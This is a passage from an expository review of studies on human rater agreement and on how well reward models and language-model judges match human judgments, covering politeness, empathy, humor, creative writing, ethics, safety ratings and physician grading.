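Bai and colleagues compared the researchers, the crowdworkers and a reward model on about 320 pairs. The reward model agreed most with the crowdworkers, whose choices it had trained on. Its largest version agreed with the researchers slightly more than the crowdworkers did. One would expect this if individual crowdworkers made random errors that canceled out in training. But the sample is small and may be unusual, because the model's accuracy on it was several points lower than on the full test set.

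Some of the crowdworkers' errors didn't cancel out. The workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, even though they had been told that lying isn't helpful. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model scored 86%, compared with a mean human score of 75% reported by another team. But it was wrong with high confidence on three items, each time scoring a polished, misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. Raters who don't check facts can easily agree on such an answer.

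Researchers also use general-purpose language models as judges, which can predict the average rater better than individual raters do. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, 468 people rated 900 responses, with about five ratings per response. Measured by Krippendorff's alpha, the average person's agreement with the mean of the other raters was 0.320, while the agreement of OpenAI's o3 with the raters' mean was 0.583. The researchers also looked at cases where o3 and the raters disagreed, and they tended to agree with o3. Low agreement between individuals evidently did not prevent o3 from predicting their average. Predicting one person's label is still difficult. For Meta's chat characters, reward models for engagement matched only about 60% of single labels.

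### Politeness on two websites

*A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) provides one of the clearest comparisons for tone. The researchers had people rate the politeness of 4,353 two-sentence requests between Wikipedia editors and 6,604 from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Five people rated each request by imagining that a co-worker had emailed it to them and moving a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". The researchers corrected for differences in how people used the slider and averaged the five scores.

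They then sorted each site's requests into quarters by average score and counted how often all five raters had moved the slider in the same direction. On Wikipedia, the raters were unanimous on 62% of the least polite quarter and 51% of the most polite quarter, but on only 8% and 3% of the two middle quarters. On Stack Exchange, the figures were 37% and 46% at the extremes and 4% and 6% in the middle. The sorting explains part of this contrast, because requests with scores on both sides of neutral usually get a middling average. Still, people seem to recognize clear courtesy and clear rudeness but have no shared view of the requests in between.

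The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish the most polite quarter of requests from the least polite quarter, leaving out the middle half. As a human benchmark, they collected three new ratings per request and checked whether the average correctly classified the request as polite or impolite.

| | Wikipedia requests | Stack Exchange requests |
|---|---|---|
| Three new raters | 86.7% | 80.9% |
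| Classifier trained on the same site | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Classifier trained on the other site | 75.4% | 67.5% |

Raters agreed more about Wikipedia requests, and classifiers trained and tested on the same site were also more accurate for Wikipedia. The difference between the sites was nearly six points for both people and classifiers, so agreement predicted quite well which site would be easier. However, this compares only two sites, and all of these figures are higher because the middle half of the requests was excluded. If the Wikipedia classifier did no better than chance on that half, its accuracy over all Wikipedia requests would be about 67%.

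Agreement doesn't explain the drop in the last row, because the Stack Exchange labels were the same in both tests. The classifier trained on Wikipedia did 10.7 points worse on them than the one trained on Stack Exchange. The raters had the same instructions for both sites, so the likely cause is that people phrase requests differently on each. The classifiers relied on words and on patterns such as the position of "please", which sounds polite in "Could you please say more" and rather curt at the start of "Please do not remove warnings". Adding such patterns to a classifier that used only single words raised both within-site and cross-site accuracy by three to four points but didn't close the gap between them.

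### Empathy

Some aspects of tone are much easier to agree on than others. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, asked three experts, a group of crowdworkers and several language models to rate 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They rated 21 aspects of the replies, taken from four published or new rating schemes. Median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts. Against the experts' median rating, it was 0.60 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.33 for the crowdworkers.

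The table gives some of the aspects, with the range across the three pairs of experts.

| Aspect of the reply | Experts with each other | Gemini with experts | Crowdworkers with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explores the person's experiences | 0.74–0.84 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Gives practical advice | 0.69–0.81 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.62–0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Is relevant to the conversation | 0.44–0.58 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
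| Paraphrases to show understanding | 0.37–0.47 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.35–0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed less when they had to infer what the speaker intended or how the listener would feel. Across all 21 aspects, the experts' agreement with each other correlated with Gemini's agreement with them (r = 0.67), which fairly strongly supports the idea that agreement among raters predicts how well a model will do.

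Some of this correlation could come from kappa itself, which falls for people and models alike when nearly all replies deserve the same rating. But the same effect should then appear for crowdworkers, and their agreement with the experts correlated at only 0.17 with the experts' agreement with each other. The correlation also has exceptions that matter to anyone building a reward model. Experts agreed moderately well on whether a reply dismissed someone's feelings, but Gemini's ratings mostly didn't match theirs.

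Kumar and colleagues describe the models as approaching expert reliability, which is a lower standard than it sounds. If weighted kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, and the median of three ratings like their average, a model with as much random error as one expert would reach a kappa of about 0.68 with the experts' median, and a perfect model would reach about 0.90. Gemini reached 0.60, so it still has plenty of room to improve, even though it agrees with the median slightly more than the experts agree with each other.

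It is also unclear whether the experts' standard is the right one. For six of the aspects, the people who had sought support also rated the replies. Their ratings agreed better with the crowdworkers' (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that support-seekers and crowdworkers may both have rated generously, which would make them look more alike than they are. Still, a reward model trained on the experts' fairly consistent ratings would learn what communication experts value in a reply, which could differ from what comforts the person who receives it.

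### Humor

Agreement about jokes is very low, and the studies that measure it are small. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people picked the funnier joke in each of 60 pairs, and the reported agreement was 31.7%. If nobody could choose a tie, this must be the share of unanimous pairs, which corresponds to a pairwise agreement rate of about 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A language model matched the human consensus on 58.3% of the pairs. With only 60 pairs, that result is compatible with anything from chance to about 70% accuracy.

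*HumorRank* (2026) compares people with language models on 90 pairs of jokes and finds no significant difference between human–human agreement and one model's agreement with people, but a sample this small could miss a large difference. It also calculates Krippendorff's alpha from the name of the AI system that wrote the winning joke, as if raters could pick any system, although each pair offered only two. If ten systems appeared equally often, raters who chose at random would get an alpha of about 0.44, which looks like moderate agreement. *HumorGen* reports an alpha of 0.412 for its human and AI judges together. If it used the same method, that would explain how alpha could be that high with so few unanimous pairs.

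A much larger study, *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026), has no agreement rate. It used 4,947 rounds of the party game Cards Against Humanity, in which a player picks the funniest of ten cards to complete a sentence. Five language models matched the player's choice 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random picks. Choosing the most popular card would have scored 19.1%, and a model trained on players' choices scored 19.8%. Each round had only one player, so nobody knows how often a second player would have made the same choice. If the two would agree only 15% of the time, 18% is a good score.

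The models' mistakes partly reflected a fairly stable taste in jokes that differed from the players'. When Fettach and colleagues shuffled the cards and asked again, each model repeated its choice 50% to 63% of the time. The models also agreed with one another on 21% to 45% of rounds, more than any of them agreed with the players. Four of the five picked jokes about bodies and bodily functions far more often than people did, and all five favored certain positions in the list.

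Language models' ratings of humor sometimes differ from people's even when people agree with each other. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) uses oogiri, a Japanese game of witty answers to a prompt. People consistently rated answers unrelated to the prompt as unfunny, but the models' ratings of those answers diverged from theirs.

### Creative writing with the errors removed

Most preference data mixes taste with correctness, so a reward model can score well by spotting mistakes. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test, WritingPreferenceBench, to separate the two. It contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres, from poetry and fiction to advertising and product manuals. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the request.

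Eleven raters, who had experience judging creative work and eight hours of training each, then scored texts from 0 to 3. A 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 3 meant original enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three raters favored the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too far apart. They measured agreement between raters at the end of training but don't report it.

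They tested seven existing reward models. Four were scalar models, which read a text and output one number. The other three, from the RM-R1 family, write out reasoning before giving a judgment.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
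| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The scalar models averaged 52.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Fourteen general-purpose language models used as judges did little better, averaging 53.9%. Ying and colleagues conclude that ordinary reward models mainly detect errors, and that judging taste may require a model to reason first.

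The first conclusion is plausible, but the second rests on a single model. The two RM-R1 models built on DeepSeek's work also reason before they judge, and they scored between 50% and 63%, much like RM-Mistral-7B, which doesn't reason first. Among the general-purpose judges, those with special reasoning abilities did no better than the rest. Reasoning alone therefore can't explain why RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B did so well.

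Some of the entries are also doubtful. AceMath-7B, a reward model for mathematics, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, a general one nearly four times its size, have the same English scores in seven of the eight genres and differ by exactly one point in the eighth. Their averages and standard deviations are also the same. Two unrelated models would almost never produce such a match, so at least one row is probably a copying error. Leaving out both rows raises the scalar average only to 54.7%, but removes half the evidence for the paper's claim that the 27B model is no better than smaller ones. The discussion section also gives the accuracy of the best bilingual reward model as 62.5%, which doesn't match the 81.8% and 73.3% in the results.

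The large swings between genres deserve less attention than the paper gives them. AceMath-7B scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B scored 81.8%, but nearly all the scores for that genre are multiples of one-eleventh. The genre apparently has only about 11 pairs, so AceMath-7B got two right and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B got nine.

The pairs also aren't closely matched for length. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of this gap, since the medians are 962 and 792, but a model that always chose the longer text might still beat chance.

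Even with these reservations, the raters' disagreement is unlikely to explain the scalar models' poor results. The preferred English texts averaged 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6, which is a wide gap on a scale that ends at 3. Some of that gap must come from raters' errors, because choosing pairs with different scores also selects for those errors, and new raters would agree with the labels less often. But RM-Mistral-7B's 62.6% on 1,200 pairs is far too high to be chance, and if the 81.8% is genuine, most of the labels follow a pattern that a fairly small model can recognize.

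The more likely explanation is that none of the seven models tested on WritingPreferenceBench had trained on its raters' judgements. The reward models for summaries and for InstructGPT had learned from the same people whose choices they later predicted, and their accuracy came close to the agreement rate. Raters can agree on a distinction that a given model has never learned, and in that case their agreement indicates only what the model might learn from their labels.

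Later language models have the same difficulty. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 526 of the pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and the results were averaged, so a judge that always picked the first text would score 50%. The last column below is a rough calculation of accuracy on the pairs where the judge chose the same text in both orders.

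| Judge | Accuracy | Choice changed with the order | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 have similar accuracy for different reasons. Most of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choices depended on the order in which the pair was shown, but it was right about 72% of the time on the rest, which were probably the easier pairs. Kimi-K2.6 almost always made the same choice in either order but agreed with the raters only slightly more often than chance, so its writing preferences must differ from theirs. Written criteria didn't help Kimi-K2.6 and made little difference to the other judges except GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose by between four and five points.

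## Ethics, safety and medical advice

People agree almost completely about some moral questions and barely more than chance about others, so an agreement rate for "ethics" depends heavily on which cases the researchers chose. Agreement rates for safety and medicine also depend on the choice of cases, but less so.

### Clear cases and contested ones

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, built the ETHICS dataset from cases that most people would find clear-cut. It has more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. The researchers avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing, had several people relabel each crowdworker's example, and discarded examples with low agreement. They also took longer stories from a Reddit forum whose users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, keeping only stories with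 at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. Two randomly chosen voters on such a story would agree at least 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²).

The commonsense labels agreed fairly well with judgments from another country. Ten crowdworkers in India relabeled each short test example, and their majority verdict matched the original label 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings.

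High agreement didn't guarantee an accurate model. The best model in 2020 scored 90.4% on the ordinary commonsense test but 63.4% on a harder version, from which the researchers had removed examples with superficial clues. Both versions came from the same high-agreement collection, so disagreement is unlikely to explain the 27-point drop, although such filtering can concentrate mislabeled examples.

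Newer models match people's majority moral judgment about as often as another person might. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, picked 500 ETHICS items that depend on moral considerations and had three people label each one. Pairs of labelers agreed 88.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of items, while a fourth person would be expected to match it on roughly 88% to 93%. The reported kappas make the models look better, at about 0.85 compared with 0.755 between people. But together with the agreement rates, these kappas imply chance agreement of 22% for the models and 51% for the people, so they can't have been calculated in the same way.

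Agreement is lower when researchers look for difficult cases. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) had three people judge whether actions violated a set of rules, in clear and deliberately ambiguous situations. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people chose the preferable action in 100 everyday dilemmas. The table shows the results converted to agreement between two people.

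| Cases | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, Reddit stories | Was the writer in the wrong? | At least 90.5% |
| ETHICS, 500 selected items | Several kinds of moral judgement | 88% |
| Clear situations | Does the action violate a rule? | 89% |
| Ambiguous situations | Does the action violate a rule? | 78% |
| Everyday dilemmas | Which action is preferable? | 65–69% |

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) keeps the contested cases. It contains about 32,000 stories and 625,000 votes from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum of the kind ETHICS drew on. Voters could blame the writer, the other person, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. The researchers also made 10,000 pairs of short action descriptions from the stories and asked five crowdworkers which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep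 a toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

Lourie and colleagues also estimated the ceiling on each task, which is the macro F1 score of an ideal classifier given the split of people's votes.

| | Stories | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Best model by F1 | 0.305 | 0.783 |
| People | 0.490 | 0.804 |
| Ideal classifier | 0.707 | 0.846 |

The ideal classifier's score is 0.14 lower for stories than for pairs, while the model's is 0.48 lower. Disagreement can therefore explain only a small part of the model's drop. Lourie and colleagues thought the model had difficulty understanding long narratives, which is plausible for a model from 2020.

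More recent models still reproduce split opinions poorly. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 dilemmas from the same forum, with an average of 32 human verdicts each. They collected the same number of verdicts on each dilemma from language models, then compared the shares of human and model verdicts that called the behavior acceptable. The best individual models were off by 25 percentage points on average, and GPT models were off by about 34 points on the most evenly split dilemmas.

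Russo and colleagues conclude that models match people only when people largely agree. Part of this pattern comes from the measure, however. A model that always gave the majority verdict would be off by 5 points when 95% of people agree and by 45 points when 55% do, even though its majority accuracy would be perfect. The models also read rewritten versions of the posts, which may have left out details that influenced the voters.

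### Mistaken raters or no single preference

Low agreement on a moral question could mean that some raters are mistaken. They may have misread the story, missed a fact or reasoned carelessly, and would change their minds if someone pointed out the mistake. In that case, the majority label is a noisy estimate of a verdict that people would eventually share, and more raters or clearer instructions would improve it. Discussion seems to have resolved most disagreements between researchers in the 2020 summaries project.

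Low agreement among raters could also mean that they hold different values, so there is no single preference for a reward model to learn. The majority label then records which side had more raters, and a different group of raters could reverse it. Collecting more labels would give a more precise estimate of the split but would not resolve it.

The everyday dilemmas fit the second explanation better. The three raters in *Moral Safety in LLMs* agreed almost perfectly about whether a decision benefited the person described (kappa 0.92). They agreed much less about which action was preferable (kappa 0.32 to 0.36), even though they had read a description of the consequences. They apparently understood the situations in much the same way but weighed them differently.

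Asking raters to judge the same item again can't fully settle which explanation is right. It reveals momentary slips, but a rater who calls accurate vaccine advice dangerous because of a false belief will probably do so again next week. A better test would be to give raters the relevant facts and each other's arguments and see how much disagreement remains. Even that is imperfect, since people sometimes converge because they defer to the most confident person.

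People can also reach the same verdict for different reasons, and they may then disagree about another case where only one of those reasons applies. When Machidon's raters called an action wrong, they marked which of ten principles it violated, such as honesty or fairness. The average overlap between two people's lists was 0.42, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The overlap between people and models was 0.35, so the models' reasons differed from people's only slightly more than people's reasons differed from each other's. Machidon and colleagues nevertheless present this as evidence that models and people rely on different moral grounds.

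### Individual and pooled models of respect

If people hold different values, a reward model for each person should do better than one trained on everyone's labels. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested this in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* with two small groups at a Canadian university. One group watched a simulated agent collect apples on land divided among four owners and judged whether it behaved respectfully. The other judged dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one set of people or another. Within each group, everyone labeled the same 50 scenarios.

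The researchers trained small neural networks on either one person's labels or the whole group's, with up to 30 labels per person. For the car dilemmas, some networks took a list of the scenario's features as input and others took an image of it. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| | Respect | Car dilemmas, features | Car dilemmas, images |
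|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 9 | 9 |
| Agreement | 0.336 | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Accuracy of individual models | 59% | 79% | 67% |
| Accuracy of the pooled model | 48% | 77% | 77% |

Accuracy for respect is balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on respectful and disrespectful behavior, so 50% is chance. Blair and colleagues infer that pooling fails when people's values differ widely and works when those values are more alike.

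Disagreement between participants can't explain why the pooled model of respect did so badly. With a kappa of 0.336, copying another participant's labels would give a balanced accuracy of about 67%, or (1 + 0.336) / 2. The pooled model had 21 times as much data as each individual model and still did no better than chance, so it must have failed to learn even what the participants had in common. A better pooled model might have beaten the individual ones.

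In the car dilemmas, models trained on one person's labels did about as well as the pooled model when given a list of features, but they were ten points less accurate when given images. Thirty labels are very few for learning to interpret an image, and any benefit from fitting one person's values was too small to make up for that.

To learn one person's view, Blair and colleagues also had a language model discuss the person's reasons with them and then use the conversation to judge new scenarios. For respect it reached 68%, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective discussion. For the car dilemmas it reached 65%, well below the networks that read features. The participants used 12 different criteria for respect, and several changed their definition during the conversation. Some of the disagreement may have come from people who hadn't yet settled on what they meant by "respectful".

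### Safety ratings from different groups

Most safety datasets have too few raters per item to show whether groups of people judge differently. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They excluded 19 raters for low-quality work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation. People in the United States and India rated another 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each.

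Raters had to consider many kinds of harm, from violence to misinformation. *SimBench* (2025) reprints a sample item from the larger set. In it, the chatbot tells someone that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters must decide whether this is unsafe for any reason at all, which leaves a lot to their judgement.

Which group agrees most depends on the statistic. White raters agreed the most and multiracial raters the least when measured by the share of raters who chose their group's most popular answer. Latino raters agreed the most on a standard measure of inter-rater reliability. Both results can be correct, since chance-corrected agreement can be low in a group that calls nearly everything safe.

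A majority label can hide a group's view. Of the 104 raters, 23 were Black. Suppose all 23 found a reply unsafe and everyone else found it safe. The majority label would be "safe", and two randomly chosen raters would agree 65% of the time, which looks like ordinary noise. If a project picked only three of these raters at random, the chance that none was Black would be 47%, and the chance that the majority called the reply unsafe would be only 12%. Real groups aren't this uniform, but smaller differences are even harder to see with three raters. A reward model trained on the majority label would learn that the reply is safe, and a test with majority labels would count this as correct.

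### When principles conflict

Raters may share the same principles and still disagree about which one matters more. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied this in two sets of safety comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness portion of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4o decide which response in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs. In the rest, they favored the same response or neither.

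When principles conflicted in HH-RLHF, human raters most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech usually lost, as expected when raters are asked about harm. No principle won every time. The researchers ranked the principles by how well they did in these conflicts and compared the human ranking with others. The table shows the share of principle pairs that the other rankings put in the opposite order from the human one. A random ranking would reverse about 50%.

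| Compared with general human preferences | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Two reward models trained on those preferences | 14% and 21% | 16% and 16% |
| Human labels for helpfulness alone | – | 26% |
| Human labels for safety alone | – | 32% |
| Two language models trained with the reward models | 71% and 44% | 52% and 48% |

The reward models learned the human priorities fairly well. In PKU-SafeRLHF, their rankings were closer to general human preferences than the human safety-only labels were. Asking people a different question changed the priorities more than training a reward model on their answers did.

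The language models trained with these reward models were no closer to the human ranking after training than before. Buyl and colleagues take this as a sign that RLHF may not pass on human priorities, but the evidence is weak. They measured a language model's priorities by asking it which of two responses was better. On HH-RLHF, when all the principles favored the same response, one of the models chose the other about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than chance.

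The human labels also contradicted the principles in 28.9% of such cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Some probably were, but others may reflect GPT-4o's mistakes or considerations missing from the 21 principles. The reward models trained on HH-RLHF contradicted the principles less often than the labels did, about 22% of the time, perhaps because random errors in the labels canceled out in training.

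### Disagreement between physicians

Medical questions often have better and worse answers, but physicians still disagree when grading them. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether an AI answer met a criterion, such as one about referring emergencies. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Nearly all cases were graded by exactly two physicians, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

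The researchers estimated how much of the variation in verdicts came from each source. The physician accounted for 2.4% and the criterion for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained by either. The physician's share is small because it measures only leniency, meaning how readily a physician says "met" across all cases. Two equally lenient physicians can still disagree often. One might fail answers that don't send a patient to hospital, while the other fails answers that do so needlessly, and their disagreement would count toward the 81.8%.

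The unexplained 81.8% is a share of the variation in all verdicts, not just of disagreement. The statistical model has no term for the case itself, so the 81.8% also includes differences that physicians agree on, such as when two physicians both judge that one answer meets a criterion and another doesn't. The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. Two physicians disagree about 22% of the time, which accounts for about 61% of the variation in verdicts. After subtracting the 2.4% for leniency, about 59 of the 81.8 points are disagreement and the other 23 are differences between cases that physicians agree on.

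The study can't separate lasting differences from momentary error within those 59 points, because no physician judged the same case twice. Lasting differences would account for 17 of the 22 points of disagreement if physicians repeated their own verdicts 95% of the time, but for none if they did so only 78% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that momentary error could make up 20% to 40% of the leftover, based on a study in which pathologists who reread biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Such biopsies are unusually hard to classify, so the 20% to 40% estimate is little more than a guess.

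A judge model in *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) agreed with each of two groups of physicians more than the groups agreed with each other.

Borgohain and Mariathas had little success in predicting which cases would split physicians. No two medical specialties differed reliably, and simple features such as the length of the answer did only slightly better than chance. Missing information was one of the few useful clues. Physicians had separately marked whether some of the questions were uncertain, and why:

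| Uncertainty in the question | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Genuine ambiguity may have made no difference because physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty, even if they would treat the patient differently. When context is missing, each physician has to guess at the patient's situation, and their guesses may differ. Adding the missing details to the questions could reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

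## Whether agreement predicts accuracy across domains

Published agreement figures aren't directly comparable, so the best evidence comes from studies that use a single method to measure both human agreement and machine accuracy on many tasks. In most of these studies, models match people's judgements better on tasks where people agree more. Part of this relationship arises because researchers use the same noisy labels to measure agreement and accuracy. Nearly all of the evidence concerns general-purpose language models acting as judges, not reward models trained on preferences.

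### One method, many tasks

The most systematic comparison comes from political science. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published studies, such as whether a text uses moral rhetoric. They drew 100 texts at random from each study's material and labeled them independently, following written instructions and without discussing hard cases. Thirteen language models labeled the same texts using the same instructions.

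Krippendorff's alpha among the three people ranged from −0.02 for emotive rhetoric to 0.87 for negative campaigning. The table splits the studies in half by alpha and leaves out the oldest model, Mistral 7B, which did worse than the rest.

| | People with each other | Models with people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher agreement | 0.61 | 0.47–0.64 |
| Seven studies with lower agreement | 0.28 | 0.29–0.44 |

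Human agreement correctly predicted which half would be harder for the models but overstated the difference. On the harder half, alpha among people was 0.33 lower, while alpha between models and people was only about 0.2 lower.

Raw agreement and alpha can rank the same questions differently. The coders agreed on 90% of texts when asked whether commercial issues came up, and on 72% for the gun control question. Yet alpha was lower for commercial issues (0.37 against 0.41) because so few texts mentioned them.

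Nakamura and colleagues also changed the agreement rate while keeping the texts the same. For a question about an adversary's domestic politics, they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha among people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with people. Two small models did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder to follow. This is only one question, but it shows that the texts did not cause the whole difference.

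The relationship is less clear in JUDGE-BENCH, an earlier collection of 20 datasets of human judgements on properties from grammar to toxicity. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) had 11 language models repeat these judgements. For 14 sets of judgements, they also estimated how well one rater matches the raters' combined verdict. The correlation between this estimate and GPT-4o's score works out at 0.80 across the six sets with categorical judgements and 0.62 across the eight with graded ones.

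The 0.80 correlation depends heavily on two sets of safety ratings from DICES, where people agreed little and GPT-4o's kappa was below −0.2. Without them, the correlation is 0.32. Random disagreement among raters can lower a model's kappa to zero but not below it, so something else must have lowered the kappas on the safety ratings. Bavaresco and colleagues partly blame the models' built-in safeguards. They conclude that the difficulty of the tasks for people doesn't fully explain the wide variation in the models' scores.

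In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) had human coders and seven models identify six kinds of synchronized behavior, such as singing and marching, in descriptions of rituals. They found a correlation of 0.61 between the coders' kappa and the models' F1 scores. Six behaviors are too few for a reliable correlation, and both kappa and F1 tend to be low for behavior that rarely appears. High agreement also didn't guarantee accuracy. The coders' kappa for singing was 0.92, but the models' average F1 was 0.57.

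### Items that divide raters

Agreement also varies between items within a single task. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sorted items by how many raters gave the most common label, then checked how well a language model matched that label. The table shows the results for Claude 3 Sonnet on MNLI, where five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

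| Items | Alpha between people | Alpha between model and majority | Model matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five raters agree (58% of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agree (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Fewer agree (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

The model was more accurate on items with more agreement. Over all items, it seemed to match people about as well as they matched each other. Elangovan and colleagues call this apparent match an illusion created by the contested items, because the model matched people less well than they matched each other on the items where people were certain.

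The comparison makes the shortfall look larger than it is. People agree perfectly on unanimous items by definition, but a sixth person wouldn't always agree with the other five. The shares in the table imply that a sixth rater would match a unanimous five at least 92% of the time, only slightly above the model's 89%. On SNLI, a similar dataset, the gap is wider, at about 91% for a sixth rater and 80% for the model.

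On contested items, exceeding human agreement is weak evidence that a model is accurate. If two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, their agreement is zero, but any third answer, even a coin toss, matches one of them.

Elangovan and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in preference pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. Across the three chatbot pairings they report, GPT-4 matched the majority on 78% of comparisons where raters were unanimous (40 of 51) and 66% of those where between 60% and 80% of raters agreed (39 of 59).

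### Professional work, judged whole or in parts

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations and had experts compare AI systems' work with a human professional's. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. A tie counts as half an agreement with a win or a loss, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%.

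Agreement and accuracy were both highest for the weaker AI systems, whose work was easier to tell apart from the professional's. Every system did the same tasks, so the domain stayed the same, and the two figures rose together because some comparisons were easier.

Agreement is much higher when experts check narrow facts instead of choosing the better piece of work. In *MKA* (2026), Singh, Yogin and colleagues at Google DeepMind had three experts grade 50 pieces of AI-generated professional work against detailed criteria, such as whether a computed value fell within a given tolerance. By GDPval's measure, the experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time, and an automated grader based on GPT-6 Luna agreed with them 96.2% of the time.

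GDPval and MKA fit the idea that agreement predicts accuracy, although they use different graders as well as different questions. But within MKA, disagreement among the experts explains almost none of the grader's errors. The grader contradicted the experts' majority on 3.8% of criteria, mostly by passing work that the experts had failed. Sometimes it gave credit for a value that appeared in the work but wasn't the final answer. The experts could also open the task's input files, while the grader had only the finished work and the criteria.

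Despite the 99.8%, the experts might disagree on which piece of work is best. One expert wrote the criteria for each task, with weights from 1 to 5, and another reviewed them. Two people can agree that a report has the right figures and a cluttered layout but disagree about how much the layout matters.

High agreement can also coincide with very poor accuracy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people score 300 answers from 0 to 100, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. The scores from two small language models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the people's average. The models scored consistently, giving an answer exactly the same score three times in a row in 97.3% and 92.3% of cases, but their scores were too high by 23 and 10 points on average.

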